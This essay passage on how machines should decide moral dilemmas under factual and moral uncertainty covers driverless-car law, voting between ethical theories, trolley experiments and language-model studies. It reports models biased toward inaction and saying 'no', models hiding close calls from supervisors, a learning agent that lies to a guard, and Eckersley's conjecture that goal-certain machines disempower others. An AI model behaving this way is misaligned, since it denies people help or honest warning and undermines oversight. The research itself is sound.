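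An expert group of the European Commission, which made twenty recommendations in 2020, regarded a crash dilemma as the extreme case of the risk management that a car does all the time. The group thought a car's behaviour in a dilemma could be ethical if it followed from a fair distribution of risk in everyday driving. It also wanted cars to correct existing inequalities, for example by driving more cautiously near cyclists so that cyclists are as well protected as other road users.

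The German commission said little about how cars should divide risk when no crash is imminent. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) find the European advice incomplete on this too, because they say it assumes that a crash is unavoidable. That seems slightly unfair, since the European group started from everyday risk, but its recommendations do not settle whether a car should cross a solid line to pass a slow cyclist. The 18 specialists Suryana and colleagues asked about that case consistently ranked safety first and were prepared to bend traffic rules in some circumstances.

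Some of these principles have since become law. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and, when a danger to life is unavoidable, does not weigh people by personal characteristics. The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles contains the same prohibition and also forbids a car to rank the lives of people outside it below those of its passengers, which rules out the selfish planner. Neither law sets the weights on total risk and equality. Paulo and Kirchmair have since written a book on regulating such dilemmas. In *Enter Technico*, a review of the book, Hölzer (2025) describes its message, that the public has to decide whom these cars save, as hard to accept.

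The legal rules also assume that the car has correctly detected the people around it. Putting life before property is simple when a car must choose between a pedestrian and a parked van, but neither law specifies how likely it must be that a shape is a person before the car has to hit the van instead. The prohibition on using personal characteristics has a similar gap. A planner can give a child and an adult the same weight, as the law requires, while its detector gives the child a lower p. If the planner multiplies by p, it will protect the child less, even though nobody programmed it to consider age.

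## When the machine is unsure which moral theory is right

A planner that multiplies each risk by p allows for doubt about whether a person is there, but not for doubt about whether reducing total risk is the right aim. Philosophers call doubt about moral principles "moral uncertainty". In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who has £20 and can buy either a meal out or bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do, but she doesn't know whether she has to give it away because she is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers.

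### Whether it is a person, and whether it counts

Suppose a shape on the side track has a 50% chance of being a pig and is otherwise a sack of feed. The engineers have a credence (degree of belief) of 20% that a pig's death matters as much as a human death, and 80% that it doesn't matter at all. If they multiply the 50% by the 20%, hitting the shape counts as 0.1 of a human death. A better camera would move the 50% close to 0 or 100%, but it wouldn't change the 20%.

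Other facts might change the 20%. If the engineers doubt whether pigs feel pain, biologists may be able to help. But people who agree on everything biologists can measure may still disagree about whether feeling pain is what gives a being moral standing.

Moral doubt is also harder to manage than p, for two reasons. First, engineers can check a detector's calibration against real objects, but nobody can collect a thousand moral claims held with 20% credence and count the true ones. Second, moral errors don't average out. If a fleet of machines hits 1,000 such shapes and the detector's errors are independent, about 500 will be pigs. But those 500 deaths either all matter as much as human deaths or don't matter at all, so moral doubt behaves like an error that every machine in the fleet shares.

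### Follow one theory, average them or let them vote

The simplest response is to act on the theory with the highest credence and ignore the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has a 49% credence that the animals of some species have moral standing, and who could slightly benefit a human by doing those animals massive harm. The rule allows the harm because the theory this person finds most likely permits it. This is the same mistake as labelling a shape "object" because its p is only 0.49.

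The rule's recommendations also depend on how finely someone divides theories. If a machine has 60% credence in counting deaths and 40% in a ban on killing, it counts deaths. If its designers then notice that counting deaths comes in three versions and give each 20%, the ban becomes the favourite, although nobody has changed their mind. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who once defended the rule, has since abandoned it because it can recommend a series of choices that every theory the person takes seriously rates as worse than an available alternative.

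MacAskill and colleagues defend a default rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given theory. For each option, the machine multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by the probability the machine assigns to that theory, then adds up the results. It picks the option with the highest total. The rule weights moral theories by probability, much as the expected-harm rule weights possible facts.

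Some theories don't supply the figures this calculation needs. A theory may rank murder as worse than lying without specifying how much worse. One response is to treat the theories as voters, giving more votes to those with more credence. Voting methods can work with rankings alone, and some also avoid comparing one theory's figures with another's.

### The switch at 60 to 40

Suppose a machine at Thomson's switch has 60% credence in a theory that counts deaths and 40% in one that forbids killing and gives no weight to deaths the machine allows. Under the second theory, a killing might score −1 or −10. Both scales represent the same theory, because both rank leaving the lever alone above pulling it.

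| | Credence | Leave the lever | Pull the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count deaths | 60% | −5 | −1 |
| Forbid killing, scored at −1 | 40% | 0 | −1 |
| Forbid killing, scored at −10 | 40% | 0 | −10 |

Leaving the lever alone has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 × −5 = −3 on either scale. Pulling it scores −0.6 − 0.4 = −1 on the small scale, so the machine pulls it. On the large scale, pulling scores −0.6 − 4 = −4.6, so the machine leaves the five to die. The machine's choice changes at the point where a killing scores −6.

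If s is the size of that score, the machine behaves as if its weight on killing, k, were 1 + 2s/3, which is about 1.7 on the small scale and 7.7 on the large one. Designers who account for moral uncertainty therefore still choose k, but indirectly, through their credences and the exchange rate between the theories. If they represent the ban as absolute by making s infinite, even a 0.1% credence in it stops the machine from pulling the lever.

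Philosophers have tried to base a common scale on what the theories share. If deaths the machine allows mattered on both theories, one such death could serve as the shared unit. This works for a theory on which killing one person is as bad as allowing ten to die, but not for a theory on which allowed deaths don't matter.

Another approach, proposed by Ted Lockhart, gives every theory equal influence before multiplying by credence. It treats the gap between the best and worst available options as the same size for each theory. At the switch, pulling the lever would then score 0.6 and not pulling it 0.4, so the machine would pull. The scores would be the same with two people or five million on the main track, because rescaling the gap removes the information about how many lives are at stake.

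When moral theories vote, the result can depend on how the designers divide them. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) work through another 60 to 40 switch case, in which each theory's voting budget equals its credence and a vote uses up the square of its size. Counting deaths gets √0.6, or 0.77 votes, and the ban gets √0.4, or 0.63, so the machine pulls the lever. If the designers split the ban into two versions with 20% credence each, the two together get 2 × √0.2, or 0.89 votes against pulling, and the machine leaves the lever alone. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards.

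### Trolley problems on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman built what they describe as the first concrete implementation of moral uncertainty. Their software agent moves around a small grid while a trolley advances one square at a time towards a group of 1 to 10 people. If the agent is standing on the switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto the side track. The agent divides its credence between utilitarianism, which here counts everyone harmed, and a form of deontology, whose rules count only harm the agent causes.

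The grid has four versions. The switch version has one bystander on the side track. The push version has two people there, and the agent can instead push a large man in front of the trolley. In the guard version, the agent can push the man only after lying to a guard who protects him. The doomsday version is the switch version with an added button that harms a great many people.

| Outcome | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
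|---|---|---|
| Trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Agent diverts it onto one person | −1 | −1 |
| Agent diverts it onto two people | −2 | −1 |
| Agent pushes the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Agent presses the doomsday button | −300 | −10 |

Ecoffet and Lehman first confirmed that expected choiceworthiness gave different results when they multiplied deontology's scores by ten. They then compared two voting systems. In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes to cast for or against the agent's possible moves. Each program learns to vote in the way that gets its theory the best result. In variance voting, a theory's vote for a move is the total score expected under that theory to follow from the move, divided by how widely the theory's scores typically vary between moves, so no program can vote tactically.

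In the switch version, the theory with more credence always won under Nash voting, regardless of how many people were on the track. Each theory's program used its whole voting budget because there was only one choice, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems in a row and made the budget cover both, the programs saved votes if few lives were at stake in the first. The number of people then began to affect the outcome, as it already did under variance voting with a single problem.

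The push version includes a compromise, which is to divert the trolley onto two people. With five people on the main track, equal credences and unadjusted scores, diverting averages −1.5, while pushing and doing nothing both average −2.5. Variance voting chose to divert when the credences were similar. Nash voting almost never did, because the program with slightly more credence could always determine the outcome. Nash voting did occasionally choose the compromise when the programs had trained without information about which theory they were competing against.

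The doomsday button exposed a flaw in variance voting. Pressing it is never the best choice under either theory, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley. The button did not affect Nash voting.

A simplified calculation with a single decision shows the cause. At 60 to 40, with X equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10, variance voting diverts the trolley when X is above about 4.5. The button's −300 greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian scores, which shrinks every other utilitarian vote. The agent would then divert only if there were at least about 22 people on the main track.

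The same calculation suggests a problem even without a button. If X could be anywhere from 1 to 100, the agent would divert only when at least 40 people were on the track. It would let five people die because other situations could have involved as many as 100. Variance voting makes deontology's scale irrelevant, as its designers wanted, but the result depends on which situations they average over. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the same difficulty for the philosophical version of the method, since there may be no principled way to choose those situations.

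### Why Q-learning lied to the guard

In the guard version, Ecoffet and Lehman also tried Q-learning, a standard training method that values each move by assuming the best possible move will follow it. The agent often lied to the guard and then didn't push the man, which is worse than doing nothing by deontological standards and no better by utilitarian ones.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose lying scores −0.5 under deontology, four people are on the track, and the two theories have equal credence. Once the agent has lied, pushing is better by 3 under utilitarianism but worse by 4 under deontology, so the agent doesn't push. But Q-learning calculates each theory's values as if that theory alone would choose the next move. Under utilitarianism, the lie gets the full gain of 3, because a utilitarian would go on to push. Under deontology, it loses only 0.5, because a deontologist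 would not push. Lying therefore wins the first vote, even though pushing will lose the second.

Researchers call this the illusion of control. Ecoffet and Lehman removed it by training on the move the agent would actually make next, a method called SARSA. In the example, the utilitarian value of the lie falls to zero because no push will follow, and the agent leaves the guard alone. Any machine whose theories share control over several steps could make the same mistake. A car might swerve only halfway because one theory favoured the full manoeuvre and another then blocked its completion.

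These tests were small, with one training run per variant. Nash voting often failed to settle on a stable policy, and in those cases Ecoffet and Lehman reported the result they judged most representative. The tests also gave the agent the exact value of X and never required it to decide whether anything on the track was a person.

### What researchers have built since

*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) applies expected choiceworthiness to AI models that each follow a different ethical theory. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) combines moral uncertainty with uncertain outcomes over a sequence of actions. Its planner can represent the situation differently for each theory, as numbers, duties or traits of character. It compares plans using Hansson's procedure, in which one imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the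 choice was defensible at the time. The test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) argues that a machine's credences in moral theories should change with the situation. Its example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. FROBO can save an unconscious patient in one room or, in another, a stock of insulin that many diabetics may need if the blockade lasts. It starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rule to help anyone in immediate danger. Because FROBO has little time or computing power to forecast the blockade, Szabo and Modgil multiply its utilitarian credence by 0.1 when it evaluates the insulin room. After rescaling, its utilitarian credence is 13% when it evaluates that room and still 60% when it evaluates the patient's.

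Szabo and Modgil prove that a robot using different credences for different options can choose an option that every one of its theories ranks lower. In their example, one theory scores the insulin room 1 and the patient's room 0, and the other scores them 4 and 3. FROBO's credences in the two theories are 60% and 40% for the insulin room, but 13% and 87% for the patient's room. The weighted totals are therefore 2.2 for the insulin room and 2.61 for the patient's room, so FROBO picks the patient's room even though both theories score it lower. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they don't think it is necessarily a defect.

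It looks more like a sign that they have treated doubt about the facts as doubt about morality. FROBO is unsure how long the blockade will last. It could lower its estimate of the probability that the insulin will be needed, and so of the expected number of lives saved, while staying just as confident that saving lives is what matters.

Most work with language models has taken other approaches. *MoralReason* (2025) trains them on 680 ambiguous scenarios to reason from a chosen framework (utilitarian, deontological or virtue ethics) and apply it to new cases. This training could supply the theories for a vote, but not the credence to give each one. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) pools the moral scores of several language models and gives more reliable models more influence, so the voters are models instead of theories.

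### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

All these methods of combining theories are meant to produce a single ranking of the options. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that a machine making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have such a ranking. The argument starts from proofs in population ethics, which compares possible populations by how many people they contain and how well those people live. The proofs show that several principles that seem hard to deny together lead in a circle, with each population better than the next and the last better than the first, so no complete ranking can satisfy them all.

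Eckersley would treat such a circle as evidence that some of the comparisons are uncertain, and he offers two ways to build this uncertainty into a machine. A partial ordering leaves some pairs of options unranked. He proves that at least two comparisons in the circle must be left open, because if only one were, the others would settle it. An uncertain ordering instead gives a probability that one option is better than another. Any complete ranking must violate at least one of the principles that form the circle, so the probabilities of violating each one must add up to at least 1. In a circle of n comparisons, at least one of those probabilities must therefore be 1/n or higher. With four principles, the machine has to accept at least a 25% chance of violating one of them.

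An article in MIT Technology Review applies the idea to weapons. With a partial ordering, a system could rank both friendly soldiers and friendly civilians above enemy soldiers without ranking the two friendly groups against each other. With an uncertain ordering, it might put friendly soldiers first with 75% probability and friendly civilians first with 25% probability. Eckersley suggests that such systems could give people a menu of options and let them choose.

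One of Eckersley's rules is to take the option most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. If the margin is 30 percentage points, the machine at the 60 to 40 switch would ask, because the lead is only 20 points. Asking is sensible for a hospital with an hour to decide, but waiting for an answer at the lever has the same result as obeying the ban on killing, since the machine doesn't pull it in either case. Eckersley concedes that none of the ways to choose between two unranked options is ideal, and he thinks real trolley problems will be very rare for driverless cars.

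An uncertain ordering also leaves out how much better one option is than another. A machine that takes the option most likely to be best would harm the animals in the encyclopedia's example, because harming them has a 51% chance of being slightly better and a 49% chance of being an atrocity. The machine could instead choose at random, in proportion to the probabilities, but this is dangerous if it chooses often. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine a theory with 0.1% credence that favours shutting down the internet forever. After 1,000 random draws, there is a 63% chance that the machine has acted on it at least once.

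Eckersley's proofs concern populations, and he only conjectures that similar results hold for other conflicts of value. He also conjectures that powerful machines certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain ones will not unless others threaten a wide range of goals. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives some support to his more modest point that a machine should be able to show when it is undecided. It found that language models choosing between kidney patients expressed indecision far less often than people did, even when a coin flip was one of the options. Hiding a close call this way would deprive a supervisor of the warning Eckersley wants.

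### Does moral uncertainty change what one ought to do?

Some philosophers think none of these methods is needed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and that person's evidence about the facts, but not on how confident the person is in any moral theory. On their view, if killing one to save five is wrong, the bystander ought to leave the lever alone, even if he has good reason to be 60% sure that pulling it is right.

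Weatherson objects to the motive behind hedging. He argues that a good person cares about the people on the tracks, whereas someone who weighs up theories cares about doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. He considers the second motive a kind of fetish. But a person who spares a pig because its suffering might matter seems to be concerned about the pig. The objection also has little force against software, which engineers can judge by what it does.

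Hedden argues that hedging requires a common scale for rival theories, and that no such scale exists. The switch case supports him to the extent that the answer depended on an arbitrary choice between −1 and −10. Voting avoids that choice but introduces others. Weatherson adds that someone unsure about morality should also be unsure which method of hedging is right, then how to handle that doubt, and so on without end. Andrew Sepielli replies that allowing for some of one's doubts may still be better than allowing for none. Philip Trammell proved that, under fairly strong assumptions, the different methods eventually agree on a ranking as one goes up the levels of doubt.

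Defenders of hedging also point out that people have to act before anyone knows which theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues therefore ask which option is "appropriate", meaning the one a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs would prefer. This resembles the evidence-relative sense in which Jill "ought" to prescribe the safe drug, and an option can be appropriate even if another was right according to the true theory. Abelard Podgorski argues that ignoring moral beliefs can lead someone to choose an act that is certain to be morally worse than another available act. This can happen when their moral and factual beliefs depend on each other, perhaps because they got both from the same adviser.

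An engineer who agrees with Weatherson still has to program the machine to do something. If she programs the theory she finds most convincing, the machine will behave as though it followed the favourite-theory rule, and will likewise ignore a 49% chance of an atrocity. Weatherson could say that the engineer acts rightly if her theory is true and wrongly if it isn't, but she can't use that to choose between theories.

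Harman argues that what people ought to do does not depend on their moral beliefs, because if it did, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, and she thinks it does not. Someone can agree that such ignorance is no excuse and still hedge between moral theories, since a choice may be reasonable given a person's beliefs even if the person is to blame for holding them. But her argument limits the moral doubts a designer may build into a machine. If a company's car hits a wheelchair user, the company might plead that the detector mistook her for an object, and a court would ask how carefully the company had tested it. The court should reject a plea that the engineers were only 90% sure that her life counted.

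## What people and language models choose under uncertainty

Designers who cannot tell which moral theory is right could ask the public what a machine should do. Psychologists have asked thousands of people about trolley cases, but usually ones in which every outcome is certain. The few experiments that add probabilities suggest that people sometimes take expected deaths into account and sometimes ignore them.

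Kortenkamp and Moore (2014), in *Ethics Under Uncertainty*, gave 140 college students dilemmas about killing one person to save many, with either certain or uncertain consequences. The students rated the killing as less moral and less appropriate when the consequences were uncertain. A follow-up experiment found that neither the possibility of saving fewer lives on average nor a wish to avoid the worst case fully explained the lower ratings.

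### When people count expected deaths

In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues describe experiments they ran with the psychologist Arseny Ryazanov. In one, a man called Harry can stop a terrorist attack from killing a group of people, but his plan will kill bystanders. Participants rated how confident they were that he should go ahead, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should). Most opposed killing 99 people to save 100, and most favoured killing one to save 100. They were about evenly split on killing one to save two.

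A second study varied the number of people but kept the ratio of killed to saved the same. The average rating was almost identical for killing 1 person to save 2, 10 to save 20 and 100 to save 200. Nelkin and colleagues conclude that people reason as if constraints can be overridden above some threshold, and that the threshold depends on the ratio of lives, not the difference. Such a threshold works like k, the weight on killing. Participants split evenly on killing one person to save two, which puts the typical participant's k at about 2, whereas philosophers who think constraints can be overridden usually allow it only in catastrophes.

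Further experiments made the killing uncertain. Bob can fire a rocket that will destroy a missile heading for five people, but the rocket may kill others. Participants gave similar ratings whether the rocket was certain to kill one person or had a 1% chance of killing 100. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, so these answers fit the expected-harm rule.

The rule failed when the rescue was uncertain instead. Participants generally favoured killing four people to save five for certain, but opposed killing four for a 1% chance of saving 500, although both plans save five people on average. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people handle risk, predicts that they will prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average, but a gamble to a sure loss. Yet participants were neutral between a certain killing and a risky one. Nelkin and colleagues suggest another explanation,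 that people have a strict duty not to kill but some freedom in how they help others.

A machine that followed the expected-harm rule would treat doubt about the people on the main track the same as doubt about the person on the side track. The participants' answers suggest that many people would want stronger evidence that there is someone to save than the rule requires. The value of k also depends on the story. Approving of killing four to save five implies a k of no more than 1.25, compared with about 2 in Harry's case. Nelkin and colleagues think this is because people are more willing to act in a concrete case, such as a missile, than in one involving an unspecified "plan".

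### Raising a risk to certainty

A machine often adds to a risk that somebody already faces. Nelkin and colleagues asked whether Harry should save two people by raising four bystanders' risk of death by 25 percentage points, which adds one expected death whatever the starting risk. Participants were confident that he should if the risk rose from 0% to 25%, and that he should not if it rose from 75% to 100%.

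In another study, Harry could save the two by raising four bystanders' risk either from 0% to 95% or from 95% to 100%. Participants had no significant preference between these plans, although the first adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second only 0.2. Adding up squared risks would not produce this result, because it still makes the first plan about nine times worse. Nelkin and colleagues know of no moral theory that explains the pattern in detail. Perhaps people feel that taking away someone's last chance is a special kind of wrong, or perhaps they pay too much attention to the word "certain".

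People also like to spread risk, but only when they can compare the options. One of Bob's rockets was certain to kill one person, and another had a 25% chance of killing four. Participants who saw only one rocket gave similar ratings whichever one they saw. Those who had to choose preferred the rocket that put four people at risk. When a further study raised the expected deaths from the more widely spread risk, participants became indifferent, so they seem willing to accept some extra deaths to lower each person's risk. That preference resembles ex ante contractualism. Some of these findings need replication because they come from manuscripts that had not yet been published when Nelkin and colleagues wrote.

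### A survey with an unreliable switch

*Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) describes a program that learns from people's choices how much they value different lives. The paper's survey had six possible victims: one person, five people, 100 people, and the participant's own pet, best friend and family. Each question put one of these in the path of a train and another on a side track, which makes 30 possible arrangements. Participants could do nothing, throw a switch, push whoever was on the side track in front of the train, or jump in front of it themselves. The switch had a 0.6 probability of working and the push 0.8, while jumping was certain to save everyone else. The dataset has 360 responses, the equivalent of 12 people answering all 30 questions.

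With five people on the main track and one on the side track, doing nothing leads to five deaths. Throwing the switch leads to 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 = 2.6 expected deaths. Pushing leads to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 = 1.8, assuming, as in the program, that a failed push leaves the one person unharmed. Someone who would throw the switch but refuse to push accepts 0.8 more expected deaths.

The program gives each character's survival a fixed weight and assumes that people choose an option more often the higher its expected value. Its most likely choice matched the majority's in all 30 arrangements. The weights it learned were very close to how often each character survived under the participants' choices, though Hammond and Belle admit that their method makes such a match more likely.

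A more serious problem is that the program has a weight for each life but none for killing. Suppose a participant always does nothing because she thinks it wrong to kill. Every character appears equally often on each track, so her choices spare each one exactly half the times it appears. The program would therefore give a pet and 100 people equal weight, which would misrepresent her objection to killing as indifference to numbers.

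Hammond and Belle also used the program to calculate blame when the agent is unsure who the victims are, but not whether they are people. A hundred people are on the main track, and the five or so on the side track may be strangers or the agent's family. When the probability that they are family increases from 0.3 to 0.6, the blame for the family's deaths after throwing the switch rises from 0.264 to 0.554, while the blame for letting the hundred die falls from 0.153 to 0.110. These figures come from a formula, and survey participants did not judge this case.

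### Driverless cars and the Moral Machine

In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Björn Meder and colleagues (2019) came closer to a driverless car's situation with two experiments involving 1,638 participants. The car could stay in its lane and brake, or swerve, and either could lead to a collision with another road user. Some participants knew the probabilities and others did not. When participants knew them, their preferences varied considerably with the probabilities. They still tended to regard staying in lane and braking as a reasonable default, even when swerving had a lower expected harm. In the second experiment, participants judged the car after a collision, and a bad outcome affected their opinion of swerving more than of staying in lane.

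A preference for staying in lane could come from a higher weight on killing, but it could also be a sensible rule under uncertainty, because other drivers can predict a car that brakes in its lane and a swerving car may hit someone its sensors have missed. A designer can accept the rule for these reasons and still set k at 1.

The best-known survey, the Moral Machine, leaves out probability. On its website, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked visitors what a driverless car with failed brakes should do. Each scenario offered a choice between two outcomes, such as killing three elderly pedestrians or killing two children in the car. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.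 They had only a weak preference for leaving the car on course.

Awad and colleagues acknowledged that their scenarios left no doubt about who the characters were or whether they would die. A designer can learn from the answers that people would rather hit a dog than a child, but not what they would want if the detector gave a 60% chance of a dog and a 40% chance of a child. She could multiply the public's weights by these probabilities, but this assumes that people want expected harm minimised, and the experiments with Harry and Bob suggest that they often do not.

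The scenarios may not have measured what people think about certain deaths. Nelkin and colleagues cite evidence that participants often replace an outcome described as certain with their own, lower estimate of its likelihood. Someone who spares a child in the car may be assuming that the pedestrians could jump clear. The website's visitors also chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of the people driverless cars will endanger, even though they made 40 million decisions.

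### Whether people judge robots by the same standard

People might want machines and humans to follow different rules. Bertram Malle and colleagues found in 2015 that people blamed a human more for sacrificing one person to save several than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. A year later, Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, tested whether this depended on the robot's appearance.

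The story takes place in a coal mine, where a runaway train carrying four miners will hit a wall unless someone diverts it towards a single miner. The agent was a repairman, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or an artificial intelligence (AI) with no body. Participants rated the agent's blame on a sliding scale after learning what it had done. In the third experiment, the agent could stop the train by dropping a cart onto the track.

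| Experiment | Participants | Human: extra blame for acting | Mechanical robot: extra blame for acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, neutral wording | 633 in all | 20.1 | −7.4 |
| 2 | 941 | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| 3, text only (robot not pictured) | 423 in all | 30.7 | 0 |
| 3, with pictures | 423 in all | 17.7 | −5.1 |

A negative number means that participants blamed the agent more for doing nothing. The first experiment supported the earlier finding, but the difference disappeared when the wording emphasised the single miner. The second and largest experiment did not replicate the finding. In the third, the result for text alone has a reported p-value of 0.031, which fits a one-tailed test; a two-tailed test would give about 0.06. The result with pictures was weaker (p = 0.08). Malle and Scheutz call the effect relatively small. In the first experiment, it accounted for about 2% of the variation in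 blame.

Participants judged the humanoid robot and the bodiless AI much as they judged the repairman. In the first experiment, about 35% refused to consider artificial agents suitable targets of blame, and they often set the scale to zero. These results give a designer little reason to choose a lower k for a machine than for a person, especially since nobody knows whether the public sees a driverless car as more like the mechanical robot or the bodiless AI.

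Later work also suggests that people don't simply want robots to save the most lives. *Innocence over utilitarianism* used a rescue dilemma in which doing nothing was not an option. Across experiments with 3,752 participants and a web survey of about 19,000, people thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found across nine studies that people did not want machines making moral decisions, including on the road and in war, partly because machines lack a complete mind. Asking such people which victims a car should choose leaves out the answer they prefer, which is that the car should not decide.

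### Language models prefer inaction

Some researchers have proposed using language models, the programs behind chatbots, to simulate human participants. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024), an early comparison, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on Moral Machine scenarios. The models broadly shared the human preferences for sparing people over pets and more lives over fewer, but they tended to make less compromising choices than people did.

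Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that models had a stronger bias towards inaction than people, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. They compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems of cooperation, according to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. A second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas without changing their logic. The models were biased towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice, while people's answers stayed relatively stable.

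Both biases appeared in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in the version without chatbot training. Maier told Dolan that the company's efforts to produce what it and its users considered good behaviour had caused the biases. If so, a model's reluctance to pull the lever may come more from its chatbot training than from the moral views in the text it learned from.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can put it down. In the first version, the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so its answers favour inaction rather than a particular outcome for the deer.

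| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

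Some newer models show more of this bias than older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3 chose inaction both times at a higher rate than GPT-4o. Size seems to matter more than age, since the larger model had the lower rate in all three families that Lee and colleagues compared. In the Llama family, the rate fell from 49.1% with 8 billion parameters to 11.0% with 70 billion. None of the 13 models tested is among the strongest available in October 2026.

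These rates probably overstate the bias in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. On average, the eight models in their main test chose inaction both times on about 30% of the selected dilemmas and 17% of a random sample of the full set. Answering "no" meant inaction in both versions, so the test cannot separate a preference for inaction from the bias towards saying "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. The test had no human participants, so it does not show whether people would do better.

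The results depended heavily on the prompt. When Gemma-3-12B reasoned step by step before answering, its rate of inaction both times fell from 55% to 10%, but its rate of action both times rose from 1% to 23%. When it gave a tentative answer and then argued for the opposite, its rate of inaction both times rose to 81%. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers, and concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements do not hold up. A value of k calculated from these answers would therefore partly reflect the prompt.

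None of these language-model studies systematically varied the probability that a victim was present or was human. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compared reasoning and general-purpose models on 27 scenarios from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, an online game. The game includes mystery boxes that may contain people, and a player who has forgotten their glasses, but one or two such cases cannot show how a model's choice changes as p rises from 0.01 to 0.5. The experiments on people also varied only what would happen to the victims, not whether the victims existed.

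### Should public opinion set the weights?

The best reason to consult the public is that somebody has to choose the weights, and engineers have no special authority to do so for everyone else. The designers of the Munich planner left its weights to a future social consensus for this reason. The choice also affects the public, who may reject it. Awad and colleagues argue that even a solution that satisfied every ethicist would be useless if the public rejected it and refused to use the cars, which could lead to more deaths if the cars were safer than human drivers.

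In 2017, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues built a system that learned individual people's preferences from their Moral Machine answers and combined them to decide new cases. People can at least inspect where such a system's choices come from, which may not be possible when a company chooses k privately.

Public opinion can be unjust. Moral Machine visitors tended to spare people of higher social status over those of lower status, and the young over the old. German law forbids a car to weigh people by personal characteristics, however popular doing so would be. A majority could likewise approve a detector that misses wheelchair users, since most voters do not use wheelchairs. The format of the Moral Machine may have encouraged some of its visitors' choices. When Bigman and Gray later let people choose to treat both groups equally, most did.

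Language models would be a poor substitute for asking people, because they are biased towards inaction and can also favour some groups of people over others. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models, using dilemmas about people with legally protected characteristics. All nine showed significant biases, and the preferred groups varied with the model and the dilemma.

People's answers also depend on whether they are judging what a car should do or choosing one to buy. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon et al., 2016) reports that 76% of participants in one study thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet participants preferred to buy a car that would protect its passengers. A designer who wants to follow public opinion must therefore choose between people's moral judgments and their preferences as buyers. The moral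 judgments are the better guide, because pedestrians have no say in which car a customer buys.

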